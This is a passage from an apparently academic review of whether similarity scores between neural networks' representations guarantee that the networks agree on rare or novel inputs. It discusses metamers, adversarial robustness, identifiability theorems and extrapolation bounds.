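Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable. This method searches for small image changes that cause errors, then trains the network to give the altered images their original labels. However, many metamers from late layers remained unrecognisable, and among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

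Like people, other networks generally failed to recognise metamers generated from a standard network's late layers. Across sets of metamers, other networks' recognition rates closely tracked people's. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, so metamers also reveal disagreements between models.

People may have peculiarities of their own, but researchers can't run the same search on a person because it requires full access to the system's internal responses. Feather and colleagues point out that changes in training and design greatly reduced the networks' peculiarities, so a recognition system doesn't need to have them.

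In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) search for human metamers more directly. A participant sees a reference image, an altered version and then one of the two again, and reports which one was repeated. A program uses the answers to choose the next alteration, until it finds how large a change must be for the participant to notice it. The directions of change still come from a network's features.

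People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early-layer features than to changes in its late-layer features. Kamao and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network matches human vision less well at early stages, whereas Feather and colleagues found the worst mismatch at late ones. The two results are compatible because Kamao and colleagues tested whether people noticed any change, while Feather and colleagues tested whether people could still name the object.

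### Features that merely occur together

Two networks that use different features can also have a high similarity score because those features tend to appear in the same photographs. In *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, Jones (2022) gives the example of one network with a neuron for cat ears and another with a neuron for cat tails. Photographs with one usually contain the other, so the neurons' activities are highly correlated and CKA is high. An image with only a tail would activate only the tail neuron.

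Jones and three colleagues made such images by representation inversion. They took a target image, such as a cat, and a seed image from another class, such as a toucan. They then adjusted the toucan until one network's representation of it was close to its representation of the cat:

minimise over s: ‖Rep(s) − Rep(t)‖

where s starts as the seed and t is the target. If the network uses only tails to recognise cats, adding ears to the toucan brings its representation no closer to the cat's. The search therefore produces a toucan with a cat's tail. The neuron for tails is active on this image, but the neuron for ears is not.

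The researchers did this for many pairs of images and computed CKA between networks on the resulting images. Among nine architectures trained on ImageNet, CKA averaged 0.67 on ordinary images and was much lower on inverted ones. Some of the similarity on ordinary images came from the images themselves, because different features occur together in them.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) developed a closely related test in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. For each photograph x, they started from random pixels and searched for an image x′ that network 1 represents almost identically to x. They then used CKA to compare network 2's representations of the original photographs with its representations of the new images. The CKA score is near 1 if network 2 also ignores the changes that network 1 ignores.

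They also ran a worst-case search, which minimises

‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖ − ‖m₂(x′) − m₂(x)‖

where m₁ and m₂ are the two networks' representations. This keeps x′ close to x in network 1 while pushing them apart in network 2.

The networks were ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. These are the results, with ranges because the test gives a different value depending on which network comes first:

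| Training of the two networks | CKA on ordinary photographs | Shared invariance | Shared invariance, worst case | Same prediction on the new images (not worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 0.967 | 0.56–0.61 | 0.06–0.09 | 35–52% |
| Both adversarial | 0.937 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.08–0.10 | 89–90% |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.41–0.51 | 0.05–0.07 | 14–56% |

The standard pair had the highest CKA on ordinary photographs, but the adversarially trained pair had much more in common on the new images, so CKA ranked the two pairs in the wrong order. In the worst case, even the adversarially trained networks had almost nothing in common.

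Nanda and colleagues don't use the worst-case version in the rest of their study because it is close to zero for every pair, which makes it useless for separating better pairs from worse ones. But it is the relevant figure for judging whether a high CKA rules out disagreement. It shows that trained networks can behave like the hypothetical systems B and B′, which match on daylight photographs but not on thermal images.

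### Do robust networks converge?

The high shared invariance of the adversarially trained pair suggests that robustness might make networks alike. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022), the paper in which Jones and colleagues introduced their inversion test, reports that networks with different architectures became more similar on inverted images as they became more robust to adversarial changes. It concludes that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. If so, researchers could learn about all robust networks by studying one.

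Nanda and colleagues trained networks with three methods for making them robust. The networks had similar accuracy and similar resistance to small adversarial changes, but shared invariance between networks trained with different methods was often only about 0.5.

In 2025, Klabunde and colleagues retested this claim by comparing robust classifiers across up to seven architectures and four similarity measures. All four measures showed the rise in similarity on ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10 and a 100-category version of ImageNet, only Jaccard similarity rose significantly on ordinary images. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness in all three datasets.

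More robust classifiers agreed less often on ordinary images but more often on inverted ones. Robust classifiers are also less accurate (ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 63%), which gives them more opportunities to disagree. But their agreement on ordinary images was well below the highest level their accuracies allowed.

The disagreements were not concentrated on images that the networks represented differently. For the most robust ImageNet classifiers, CKA and two other similarity measures were higher on images where predictions differed than on images where they matched. Jaccard similarity was lower on the images where predictions differed, but by less than one neighbour in ten. In the experiments by Kolling and colleagues, however, predictions differed most on images with low individual similarity scores. A low score can therefore be a useful sign of disagreement for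 some networks but not for others.

The retest supports a narrower version of the original claim: at least in image classifiers of this type, robust training makes the features that networks use more alike, but not the labels they assign.

### Small changes to ordinary images

Controversial images and metamers often look nothing like photographs. Principal distortions, by contrast, are small changes to an ordinary image, chosen so that models differ as much as possible in how strongly they respond to them. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, start with a base image and measure how far each model's representation moves when they add a tiny distortion u. Call this model A's sensitivity, d_A(u). For two models, they look for the pair of distortions u and v that maximises

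| log( d_A(u) / d_A(v) ) − log( d_B(u) / d_B(v) ) |

Suppose u moves A's representation by 4 units and v moves it by 1, while u moves B's by 1 and v moves it by 2. The ratio is 4 for A and ½ for B, so the value is log 4 − log ½, or about 2.1. If B were a copy of A with every activity doubled, the value would be zero for any two distortions, because doubling doesn't change the ratios. For more than two models, the method maximises the variance of the log ratios, so it still needs only two distortions per image.

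The team compared AlexNet with ResNet50, another image classifier, on 100 base images. AlexNet was more sensitive to distortions in textured or high-contrast areas, often the main object, while ResNet50 was more sensitive to distortions in smooth areas such as a plain background. The same pattern appeared in copies trained from other random starting weights. The distortions also affected the two architectures' classifications differently. When the comparison included adversarially trained versions, the distortions separated the networks by training method instead of by architecture.

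A similarity score would miss differences in how two networks respond to slight distortions, because it compares different photographs, which are usually much further apart than a photograph and a slightly distorted copy. Two networks can arrange 1,000 photographs in the same way and still respond differently to a faint pattern added to any one of them.

Feather and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Berardino and colleagues, who fitted several models to people's ratings of image quality. The models fitted the ratings equally well but made very different predictions about which distortions would be most and least visible. When people judged those distortions, some models' predictions were much more accurate than others.

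No one has yet tested principal distortions with people in a similar way. The calculated sensitivities are also exact only for infinitely small changes, so a distortion large enough to see may affect a network differently than predicted.

### Language and multimodal models

Searching for disagreement is harder with text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) compared nine language models, from simple word counts to GPT-2, by checking which of two sentences each model gave the higher probability. They asked 100 native English speakers which sentence they would be more likely to encounter.

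For random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit comments, the models tended to favour the same sentence, and none predicted people's choices significantly better than another. The researchers then searched the comments for pairs on which two models disagreed. One pair was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him", a line about a video game character. GPT-2 gave the Roche sentence a much higher probability, while ELECTRA, another model, favoured the rust sentence, as did all ten people who saw the pair. On such pairs, six of the nine models did significantly worse than the noise ceiling.

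The researchers also changed sentences one word at a time to lower their probability under one model while keeping it at least as high as the original's under the other. They turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which ELECTRA rated at least as likely as the original. People usually chose the original over a new sentence that a model rated at least as likely, and every model did worse than chance at predicting choices on these pairs.

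GPT-2 is far weaker than current language models, so these results don't show how often today's models would fail. They do show that searching a collection of sentences can reveal differences that a random sample from it misses.

An exact metamer may not exist for a language model. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers, the standard design for language models, map different texts to different representations. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and their algorithm recovers the exact input text from a model's activity. But two texts with different meanings may have nearly identical representations. A readout can also give two texts the same verdict even if their vectors are far apart, because it reduces each vector to one verdict.

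*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) introduces *ContraSense*, a benchmark for models that take both images and text, made up of pictures that defy common sense. It reports that people scored 96%. Three open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters scored 35–37%, compared with an average of about 80% on normal images, and the closed models' scores fell by about 30 points. The researchers chose the pictures to target a suspected tendency to answer from common sense instead of from the image. They did not search for pictures on which particular models disagree, so such a search might find larger gaps.

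A search finds disagreements without showing how common they are. *Model-diff* (2024) addresses this for pairs of language models by estimating how many texts fall at each level of disagreement. The estimate covers all the texts to which a model assigns high probability, a much larger set than any benchmark. The method samples these texts, sorts them by how much the two models' predictions differ, and corrects for some texts being more likely to be sampled than others. But a small sample could easily miss a very rare disagreement that a targeted search would find.

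### What a search can prove

One confirmed disagreement proves that the similarity score did not rule it out. The most direct evidence comes from measuring similarity and disagreement on the same systems, as Nanda and colleagues did. The digit experiment is less direct. Its classifiers were accurate on ordinary digits, but the researchers didn't compute a similarity score between the classifiers' representations.

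A failed search proves much less than a successful one. It can fail because no controversial image exists, which Golan and colleagues note is the case if two classifiers assign exactly the same images to each of the two classes. It can also fail because it reaches an image that no small change improves, although a better image exists elsewhere. Some searches in the digit experiment produced no sufficiently controversial image, and the failures alone don't show which explanation is right.

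It is also impossible to check every image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and each value has 256 levels, so there are about 10^7,398 possible images. A million searches of 1,000 steps each would examine at most a billion of them. Searching from more starting points, or with better methods, makes a failure to find disagreement more informative, but doesn't guarantee that none exists.

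A network can also pass the metamer test without having a concept of a dog. As Feather and colleagues point out, a network that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself. And a search for disagreement between two models can't reveal errors that both make.

### Do artificial inputs matter?

One could object that these inputs will never occur in practice. No street camera will record the exact noise pattern that a network represents as a dog. For someone who only wants to count dogs in ordinary footage, the average error matters more than the error on the worst image a search can find.

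But not all the inputs were artificial. The sentences about rust and Vernon Roche came from real Reddit comments, which people could have written without trying to confuse a model. The controversial faces were computer-generated but stayed within an ordinary range of shape and texture.

An input that rarely occurs by chance can also become likely when a system selects for it. Suppose a program generates pictures and keeps the one that scores highest on a "dog" readout. If one picture in a million contains no dog but scores higher than any picture of a real dog, the program has a 63% chance of generating at least one such picture in a million attempts, and a 99% chance in five million. It would then keep a picture without a dog. A program that adjusts pixels to raise the score could find such a picture much faster.

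Feather and colleagues expect this kind of problem in signal enhancement, where a program changes a sound or image to improve a model's response to it. A hearing aid might adjust noisy speech until a network's representation of it matched the network's representation of clear speech. If the network has metamers that sound like noise to people, the adjusted speech could match perfectly and still be unintelligible.

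An attacker can run the same search, and doesn't always need access to the network's internals. In the digit experiment, Golan and colleagues estimated numerically how each change to an image would affect the classifiers' outputs. A digit image has 784 pixels, and one of their searches took 373 steps. An attacker who tested one pixel at a time would need about 290,000 queries to each classifier for a search of that length, which is a small number for a computer.

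## Which extra assumptions would extend agreement to rare and new inputs?

A similarity score doesn't limit how much two systems can differ on new inputs, and barely limits how much they can differ on rare ones, because systems that match on the scored inputs can still differ elsewhere. An extra assumption helps if it rules out such systems. Mathematicians have proved how far agreement extends under several assumptions of this kind. Trained networks mostly fail the conditions of these theorems, or meet them with constants so large that the theorems allow any amount of disagreement.

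### Smoothness

The simplest assumption is that a small change to an input changes its representation only a little. Suppose a rotation aligns system A's vectors with system B's, and call the distance between the two vectors for an input the gap. If the gap is at most h at every sampled input, and the difference between the aligned vectors changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, then at a distance r from the nearest sampled input

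gap ≤ h + Lr

The proof starts with the gap at the nearest sampled input, which is at most h, and adds the most the gap can change between that input and the one in question. Unlike the e/d limit, this limit also applies to novel inputs.

Suppose every vector has a length of at most 1, h is 0.01 and L is 5. At a distance of 0.02, the gap is at most 0.11. If a "dog" readout has a weight vector of length 2, its outputs for the two systems differ by at most 0.22, so the systems classify the input the same way whenever either output is more than 0.22 from the threshold. At a distance of 0.4, the limit on the gap is 2.01, which adds no information because vectors of this length can't be more than 2 apart.

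The bound h has to hold at every sampled input, so an average score isn't enough to determine it. With an R² of 0.95 over 1,000 photographs, h could be as large as 7.1√V.

Smoothness does let an average say something about single inputs. If the gap at some input is H, it is at least H/2 everywhere within a distance of H/(2L). Let q be the probability of drawing an input that close. Those inputs alone contribute at least qH²/4 to the average mismatch, so

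H² ≤ 4eV/q

This limit is similar to the e/d limit, but it has an extra factor of four and uses the probability of a neighbourhood instead of the probability of a concept. With an R² of 0.95, it guarantees that H² is below V only if the neighbourhood contains at least 20% of the inputs.

Sampling densely enough to keep r small everywhere is also impractical. If inputs vary in one property that runs from 0 to 1, five evenly spaced samples put every input within 0.1 of a sample. With ten independent properties, and distance measured by the property that differs most, the same coverage takes 5¹⁰ samples, or almost ten million. Photographs vary in far more than ten ways, so covering them this densely would take even more samples.

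The other obstacle is L. A number K is a Lipschitz bound for a network if the network's output never changes by more than K per unit of change in the input. If the two networks have bounds K₁ and K₂, L is at most K₁ + K₂. Finding a network's smallest bound is computationally hard, so researchers usually combine the bounds of its layers, which gives a valid but often very loose bound.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep these bounds low during training. They compared two simple networks that each classified about 45% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The ordinary network's bound was 7,618.8 and the constrained network's was 15.2, with changes in pixels and outputs both measured by root mean square. The constrained network also kept more of its accuracy under adversarial changes.

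Even a bound of 15.2 is large for this purpose. If two networks both have this bound, L is at most 30.4. If pixel values also run from 0 to 1 and the root mean square of each network's outputs never exceeds 1, the guarantee rules nothing out once two pictures differ by 0.066, or about 17 of a pixel's 256 brightness levels. With two ordinary networks, this happens at about a thirtieth of one level.

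Transformers are even harder to bound because self-attention, the component that lets each word in a text draw on the others, has no finite Lipschitz bound over all inputs. Newhouse and colleagues therefore had to modify it. They trained a transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10, which predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word) correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. When they trained a constrained model to match that accuracy, its bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

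The modified transformer stayed far below this worst case. Over 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. Its true sensitivity may therefore be far below the bound, but measurements on a sample of text can't show that this holds for other text.

A brain has no weights from which to calculate a bound. Human labels are also not smooth in this sense, because a small change near the boundary between "dog" and "fox" can switch the word a person uses.

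### Analytic functions

A stronger smoothness assumption, analyticity, appears to extend agreement to all inputs. A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series, a sum such as a + bx + cx² + … that may go on forever. If two analytic functions agree exactly on an open region of a connected domain, however small, they agree on the whole domain. Many networks are analytic because they combine only analytic operations, such as the S-shaped function tanh. Networks built from the widely used ReLU unit, which is zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones, are not analytic.

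The earlier system B′, which matches B on daylight photographs and responds arbitrarily to thermal images, could not exist if both systems were analytic and daylight photographs filled an open region. But a collection of photographs is a finite set of points, and infinitely many analytic functions pass through any finite set. Even agreement on an infinite set may not extend beyond it. For example, the analytic function x² + y² − 1 equals zero on a circle and nowhere else. If natural photographs occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible images, exact agreement on that surface doesn't determine how the systems respond to other images.

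Approximate agreement guarantees less than exact agreement. Suppose two systems' responses to an input x differ by 0.001x¹⁰. They agree to within 0.001 whenever x lies between −1 and 1, but differ by about 59 at x = 3. *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* (Trefethen, 2019) proves more generally that knowing an analytic function to within some error on one region puts no limit on its value at any point outside that region.

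A limit does exist if the functions are also bounded. Trefethen's theorems treat x as a complex number, a number of the form a + bi where i² = −1, so an input is a point on a plane. Suppose two functions differ by at most ε on a disc of radius 1, and by at most 1 on a larger disc of radius R. At a distance s from the centre, they differ by at most

ε^α, where α = 1 − log s / log R

If ε is one in a million and R is 9, the difference is at most 0.001 at s = 3 and at most 0.48 at s = 8.

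Agreement fades much faster on other shapes. If the functions are bounded only on a long strip 2 units wide and nearly agree at one end, the number of matching digits shrinks exponentially along the strip. For three digits to match about 6.3 units from that end, 45,000 must match at the end itself.

Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, studied how to extrapolate a function from approximate values at evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. For 1/(1 + x²), their guarantee stops at x = √2, or about 1.41, because the function divides by zero at x = i. If the samples are accurate to almost 16 digits, the precision of standard computer arithmetic, the extrapolated value at x = 1.2 is accurate to between four and five digits. They also proved that no other extrapolation method can do meaningfully better.

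The output of a neuron that computes tanh(100x) changes steeply near zero and becomes infinite at about x = 0.016i, so by the same calculation, a guarantee based on samples between −1 and 1 would end at about 1.0001. Published similarity scores are also far too imprecise. An R² of 0.95 leaves a typical error of 22% of the representation's spread, which is less than one digit of agreement.

### Identical outputs

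A network's design can also restrict which representations it could have. Many classifiers and language models compute the probability of a label or next token y for an input x as

p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x) · g(y′) )

where f(x) is the last representation of the input, g(y) is a vector that belongs to the label, and the sum runs over all labels y′. Dividing the probabilities of two labels cancels the sum, so

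log( p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) ) = f(x) · ( g(y) − g(y₀) )

Suppose f(x) has two dimensions and a model assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "fox" and 0.1 for "lorry". The log ratios to "lorry" are 1.95 and 0.69. These are two equations for two unknowns, so given the label vectors they determine f(x). If a second model assigns the same probabilities to every input, its representation satisfies equations with the same left-hand sides. The two representations must then be related by

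f(x) = A f′(x)

with one invertible matrix A for all inputs. This is the linear identifiability theorem.

This works only if the equations have a unique solution, which the theorem's diversity condition ensures. With m dimensions, there must be m labels whose vectors, after subtracting g(y₀), are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. There must also be inputs whose representations spread over all m dimensions. With only "dog" and "lorry" as labels, one direction of the two-dimensional representation would never affect the probabilities, and two models could use it in unrelated ways. Language models easily meet the condition on labels. GPT-2, for example, has around 50,000 tokens, and its representations have only about a thousand dimensions.

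The theorem assumes that the two models give identical outputs on all inputs, including unusual ones such as hairless dogs and thermal images. Verifying that assumption would require comparing their outputs on every unusual input. The theorem extends agreement from the models' outputs to their representations of the same inputs, not from one input to another.

### Nearly identical outputs

Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, so the theorem is useful only if it still holds approximately when outputs differ slightly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that it doesn't if the difference is measured in the usual way, by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averaged over inputs. For each input, KL divergence is the sum over labels of p log(p/p′), where p and p′ are the two models' probabilities.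 Two models can have an average KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero while their representations remain far from linearly related.

In this construction, the first model arranges its label vectors around a circle and places each input nearest to its own label. The second model uses the same arrangement with the labels in a different order. As the label vectors get longer, both models become more certain of the same answers, so the divergence between their predictions approaches zero, but the labels remain in different orders. In a simulation, making the label vectors six times as long reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the representations, which is 1 for a perfect linear match, never rose above 0.001.

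KL divergence misses the change because it gives almost no weight to improbable labels. For a photograph of a dog, suppose one model assigns 0.9998 to "dog", 0.00019 to "fox" and 0.00001 to "lorry", and a second model swaps the last two probabilities. The divergence is only 0.0005. Yet the ratio of "fox" to "lorry" is 19 in the first model and 1/19 in the second, which suggests that the models place dogs very differently relative to foxes and lorries.

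Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar reordering in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. One put trucks between cars and ships, and the other put them between cars and horses. The classifiers had almost the same test loss, but the divergence between them was about 1.1. This is evidence that equally good models can differ, but not that models with nearly identical outputs can. Their representations also had only two dimensions, which forces classes into an order that larger networks don't need.

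A stricter distance between two models' outputs guarantees similar representations when it is small enough. It compares log probabilities, so unlikely labels count as much as likely ones, and it takes the worst case over nearly all labels. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the models' m-dimensional representations is at most 2mε. That measure can't exceed 1, so the limit is informative only when it is below 1. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers were about 1.55 apart, which gives a limit of 6.2. With 768 dimensions, ε would have to be below 0.00065 for the limit to be informative.

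In 2026 the group found a simpler distance that works. A logit is the score f(x) · g(y) that a model computes before turning scores into probabilities, and the logit distance d is the root-mean-square difference between two models' lists of logits. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that

average canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ)

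where μ is the variance of the logits in the weakest of the m directions that the representation uses. A rare concept with its own direction makes μ small, so d has to be smaller still.

They also found that a small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance if neither model ever gives any label a probability below some τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. For a model with 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 0.00002, so that factor is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.0001 would allow a squared distance of over 2,300.

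Nielsen and colleagues studied what this means for concepts using bird pictures. They trained "teacher" networks from whose representations a linear readout could recover both a bird's species and an attribute such as crest colour. They then trained "student" networks to imitate a teacher's species probabilities. Students that minimised KL divergence identified species at least as well as their teachers, but linear readouts of their representations identified the attribute barely more often than chance (1 in 33). Students that matched logits kept most of the attribute information. With one version of the logit loss, accuracy on the attribute was 17 percentage points below the teacher's.

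So a student can copy a teacher's answers but lose the concepts that a person had labelled in the teacher. Matching logits gives a stronger guarantee. For any concept that a linear readout extracts from the teacher, some readout of the student has an average KL divergence from the teacher's readout of at most a constant times d². But this bound is also an average over the data. If one input in a thousand is a hairless dog, an average divergence of 0.001 still allows the student's readout to give the right answer a probability of only 37% on every hairless dog.

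### Earlier layers and hidden causes

The linear identifiability theorem covers only a network's last representation, whereas researchers often look for concepts in earlier layers. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, extended it to those. Suppose that training always leads to the same outputs, and that the layers after the one of interest stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then the representations from any two training runs match, after a rotation, reflection or shift, to within

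ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where c and Δ don't depend on the model. The square root makes the condition demanding. Distortion of 1% (L = 0.01) gives ε = 0.14 cΔ, and distortion of 10% gives 0.46 cΔ.

This guarantee is stronger than an average because it holds for every input outside a set of probability zero. It therefore covers hairless dogs, however rare they are, but not thermal images that the data never include. However, it assumes that each run reaches the lowest possible average loss over the whole distribution. A real run trained on few or no hairless dogs may be far from the best response to them with little effect on its average loss.

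Nelson and colleagues say that the condition on distortion is difficult to test. They could control distortion in small networks trained to reconstruct handwritten digits, where training runs matched more closely when the later layers distorted distances less. For larger networks, they measured the match directly. After the best linear map, the average error was 13% of the representation's diameter between two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 17.5% between two ResNet-18 image classifiers. These averages don't show how closely the worst-matched inputs agreed.

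Two runs can also match each other while both miss the human concept. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) examines when a network recovers the variables that produced its data, such as an object's position or colour. LeJEPA trains a network to give similar representations to related views, such as two frames of a video, while keeping the overall distribution of representations Gaussian (bell-shaped). If the variables that produced the data are also Gaussian, are independent of each other, and change from view to view in a simple way, the best possible network recovers them exactly, up to a rotation.

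Within the class of worlds studied, the Gaussian is provably the only distribution with this property. Whether a dog is hairless is a yes-or-no variable that is almost always "no", so it is far from Gaussian. When training falls slightly short of the optimum, the theorem limits only the mean squared error. With ten hidden variables that have a total variance of 10, a correlation of 0.9 between views, and a training loss 0.01 above its minimum, that limit is at least 0.059 over all inputs. This allows an average squared error of 59 on one input in a thousand.

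### Classes of models that extrapolate

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, give a general way to compare such assumptions. They define a function class's extrapolation uncertainty at distance δ as the largest disagreement, at any input within δ of the training data's support, between two functions in the class that agree exactly on that support. This uncertainty is zero if the training data determine the function everywhere, and infinite if they do not constrain it at all outside the support.

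| Class of functions | Extrapolation uncertainty at distance δ |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0 |
| Lipschitz bound of K | 2Kδ |
| Always rising or always falling | Infinite |

Assuming that a function is increasing still leaves infinite uncertainty about its values beyond the data, because one such function can level off just past the data while another rises steeply. Assuming that it is a flexible neural network doesn't solve the problem either. Shen and Meinshausen cite a proof by Dong and Ma that two small networks can match perfectly on one distribution and behave very differently on a wider one.

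Linear readouts belong to the best class, but only if the data vary in every direction. In the earlier example with one rare neuron per system, that neuron stays at zero if the sample contains no hairless animals. Two "dog" readouts could then give it very different weights and agree on the entire sample, but disagree on a hairless dog.

Adding noise to the input can make a model class extrapolate better, because some measurements of g(x + noise) reveal values of g beyond the largest x in the data, while measurements of g(x) + noise do not. Shen and Meinshausen proved that when g is smooth and always rises or always falls, and the noise can be arbitrarily large, the extrapolation uncertainty is zero if the noise is added to the input and infinite if it is added to the output. The result requires comparing the full distribution of responses, but a brain score usually averages repeated responses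 to the same image, which discards this information. Most vision networks also add no noise to an input when a researcher records their representations.

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to text. Its models randomly alter a prompt before predicting the next token. Distance is the number of tokens that differ, and disagreement is total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two models give to any set of next tokens. If a model has probability β of replacing each token with a random one, the extrapolation uncertainty is at most 2(1 − β)δ, whatever the underlying class of models.

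Total variation never exceeds 1, so the limit helps only when β is large. The model must replace more than half of the tokens for a prompt that differs from a training prompt in one token, and more than 95% for a prompt that differs in ten, which leaves little of the prompt to respond to. In their experiments with real text, Cen and colleagues instead inserted synonyms at random, a much gentler alteration that the formula doesn't cover. The insertions made the output of small language models more like human writing on most unfamiliar text.

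They also prove that the uncertainty is zero if the alteration treats every unfamiliar prompt the same way as some familiar one. For example, if it turns "hairless dog" and "dog" into the same mixture of phrases, all models that agree about dogs will also agree about hairless dogs, because they receive the same mixture for both. This agreement comes from removing a distinction that a human label may depend on.

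A more informative assumption is that new inputs combine familiar changes. In *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025) studied experiments that switch off genes in cells. They assume that switching off a gene shifts a cell's hidden state by a fixed amount, that these shifts add up, and that hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution. Two such models might match exactly on cells with only gene 1 or only gene 2 switched off. If they do, and those experiments are varied enough to determine the hidden states, the models must also match on cells with both genes switched off.

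If photographs worked this way, agreement on hairless dogs by day and on furry dogs at dusk would guarantee agreement on hairless dogs at dusk, but not on thermal images. In the researchers' equivalent example for genes, data on genes 1 and 2 can completely determine the hidden states but leave the effect of gene 3 unknown. On real data with combinations of genes, their method beat earlier deep-learning methods but did no better than a linear version of itself, so these results provide little evidence that its more flexible model of cells is needed.

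### Shared information

A theorem in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) seems to contradict much of this. Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. They call two representations functionally similar when they are equally useful for a task. The result covers every task whose answer depends only on the input, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a hairless dog.

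The theorem is correct, but it defines similarity much more strictly than a score does. Two representations are similar in its sense if each contains all the information about the input that the other contains. In symbols,

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

where X is the input, Z₁ and Z₂ are the representations, and I is the information that one variable adds about another when a third is already known. Almudévar and Ortega note that they use "similarity" to mean perfect equivalence.

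Information of this kind is an average over the data distribution, so a representation can lose a whole concept and still fall only slightly short of equivalence. If one photograph in a thousand shows a hairless dog, knowing whether a photograph shows one provides only 0.011 bits on average. Ten independent yes-or-no features, each true of half the photographs, provide ten bits. A representation could lose everything about hairless dogs and fall short of equivalence by about a thousandth of those ten bits.

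Novel inputs have no weight in the average, so systems B and B′ meet the definition exactly when the data contain only daylight photographs. The theorem then implies that they are equally useful for every task on those photographs, but implies nothing about thermal images.

Equal information also doesn't guarantee equal predictions. Almudévar and Ortega point out that predictions would match only if the readouts were perfect, meaning that they extracted everything the representation contains about the task. An actual readout may fall short of this, for example because it was trained on a few thousand photographs that included no hairless dogs.

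For practical measurement, they use stitching, which feeds one network's representation through a fitted map into another network's readout. They divide the accuracy of the combination by the second network's own accuracy, repeat this in the other direction, and take the lower value as the score. If both networks classify every photograph correctly on their own and the stitched versions fail only on hairless dogs, the score is 0.999.

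## Do trained networks avoid the worst case?

The two systems whose eleventh neurons respond to hairless cats and hairless dogs are mathematical constructions, not trained networks. So is the system that matches another on daylight photographs and responds arbitrarily to thermal images. These examples show that two systems can get a high similarity score and still differ on rare inputs. A defender of the scores can reply that training rarely produces such pairs. If two networks arrange ordinary photographs alike, the most likely reason is that both have learned something true about dogs and lorries, and that knowledge should apply to hairless dogs too.

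The evidence partly supports this reply. On many kinds of altered or newly collected photographs, agreement between trained classifiers falls gradually and predictably. This pattern does not hold for rare groups in which a usually reliable clue is misleading. Models can also agree with one another but all differ from people.

### Three pressures towards one representation

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different networks to learn the same representation. One is that every task and training example rules out some representations, so fewer representations can support a hundred tasks than ten. Another is that if a best representation exists, two large networks can both come close to it, while two small ones may settle on different approximations.

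The third reason is that deep networks tend towards simple fits, even though networks that give the same answers on their training data can work differently inside and large ones have room for very complicated solutions. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen with size. On this view, training is unlikely to produce the system that responds arbitrarily to thermal images, because arbitrary behaviour takes extra complexity that doesn't improve the fit to the training data.

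They also prove that convergence can extend to rare things in an idealised world. This world is a sequence of separate events, each with its own distinct image and its own distinct caption. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, and if the world is smooth enough, the dot product of the vectors for observations a and b becomes

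log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) )

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together. Each event has exactly one image and one caption, so a network trained on images and a network trained on captions arrive at the same values.

Rarity alone doesn't shrink these values. Suppose a hairless dog appears at one moment in 1,000 overall, but at one in ten near a knitted dog jumper. The ratio inside the logarithm is 100, and it would still be 100 if both frequencies were ten times lower. But a real network has to estimate the ratio from a finite record. If the dog and jumper appear together 100 times in that record, the estimate is typically off by about 10% due to chance. If they appear together only ten times, it is typically off by about 32%.

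### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth argues more broadly in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) that, for most physical systems, only a small amount of information about the system matters to things far away from it. A driver at the end of the street needs to know that a dog is in the road, but not where each of its hairs is. Wentworth equates such summaries of a system with the concepts people use, and hypothesizes that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones.

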